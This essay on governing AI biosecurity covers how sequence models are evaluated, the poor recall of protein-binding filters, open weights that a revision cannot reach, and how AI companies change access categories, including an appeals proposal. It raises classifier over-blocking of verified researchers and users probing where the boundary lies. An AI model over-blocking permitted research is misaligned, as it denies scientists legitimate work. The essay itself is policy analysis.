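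Measuring a capability is the hard part. Most existing tests involve asking a chatbot questions or checking whether it helps a person with a task, and neither method suits a model that produces sequences. The team behind Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, adapted a scientific benchmark for its biosecurity evaluation. But a good score on a computational test doesn't prove that a design would work, and making a dangerous design to test it could cause an accident. The US government has therefore asked for tests that use harmless substitutes. When Pannu and colleagues wrote, no independent biosecurity assessment of a model trained on sequences or structures had appeared.

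Few rules require such an assessment. A 2023 US order required developers to report large biological models to the government, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act exempts models used only for scientific research. More than 100 people, many of them academic developers, have signed a voluntary commitment to evaluate their systems before release. Another option is to restrict the data before anyone trains a model on it. More than 100 scientists called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

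A developer could also try to filter the model's output, but software is not good at recognising a harmful protein. Feldman and Feldman (2025), in *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons*, tested three tools that predict whether two proteins will bind. Given 13 well-known pairs of a viral protein and the human receptor it attaches to, the tools missed four to six, even though many of the pairs had been in their training data. None detected binding in any of four altered versions of one viral protein.

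The test was small and included only pairs that bind, so it can't show how often a filter would raise false alarms. Binding is also only one step in causing disease. Still, a tool that misses about a third of the well-known cases is a weak basis for judging new designs.

### Models that a revision can't reach

When a company runs a model on its own computers, a revised classifier applies to every user at once. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, and the company can't add or remove categories in that copy. Even if it publishes a safer version, people can keep using the old one.

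Academic biologists are generally expected to publish their code and weights, according to Pannu and colleagues, so this limit affects many specialised models. It also affects chatbots, because open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones. A company that takes three years to notice a danger may fix its own service long after equally capable models without the fix have spread.

Anyone deciding whether to release weights therefore has to allow for dangers that nobody has noticed yet. These dangers are a strong reason to test before release, but no test can cover them all. A strict policy against publishing weights would also have major drawbacks, since other scientists couldn't check the model or build on it.

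Feldman and Feldman conclude that governments should put more effort into responding quickly to an unfamiliar pathogen, with data at hand and factories ready to produce treatments. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) also stresses resilience, alongside better prevention and detection. A fast response works whether or not anyone listed the pathogen, but it begins only after an outbreak has started. It is therefore a reason to depend less on categories while still keeping them.

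### Who can change a category, and who can object

A company can usually revise its categories without anyone else's consent. Governments sometimes intervene, but so far mostly by controlling access to a whole model. The US government, for example, imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and has since lifted them. US officials also helped develop Anthropic's verification programme, which probably gives them some influence over who is admitted.

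Even California's requirement to publish changes doesn't cover classifiers, so users may learn of a change only when a request that used to work stops working. OpenAI can change the terms of its trusted access programme by posting a new version online, which normally takes effect at once. This lets OpenAI close a gap quickly, but a laboratory's permission may change in the middle of a project.

The same terms allow OpenAI to suspend access "in its sole discretion" and set out no appeal procedure. Anthropic's programme of free research credits includes a biosecurity assessment of each application, and Anthropic describes its decisions on applications as "final and binding". That is normal for a grant, and an unsuccessful applicant can still pay for the service. Losing access to a tool a laboratory already relies on is more serious.

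If AI companies had to invite comments and reply to them before every change, as CDC does, they would lose much of their speed advantage. They could instead make the change first and explain it soon afterwards, leaving out details that would help someone do harm. When a system blocked a verified researcher, it could name the category involved and let the researcher appeal to a qualified person, who would decide within a fixed time.

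Such appeals could help the company as well as the researcher, since a series of successful ones would reveal over-blocking. Dishonest users might appeal to learn where the boundary lies, so it would be sensible to limit appeals to people whose identity the company has checked. But appeals would not expose coverage gaps, because a user who gets a dangerous answer has no reason to complain. A company has to pay people to look for those gaps or listen to outsiders who have already found them.
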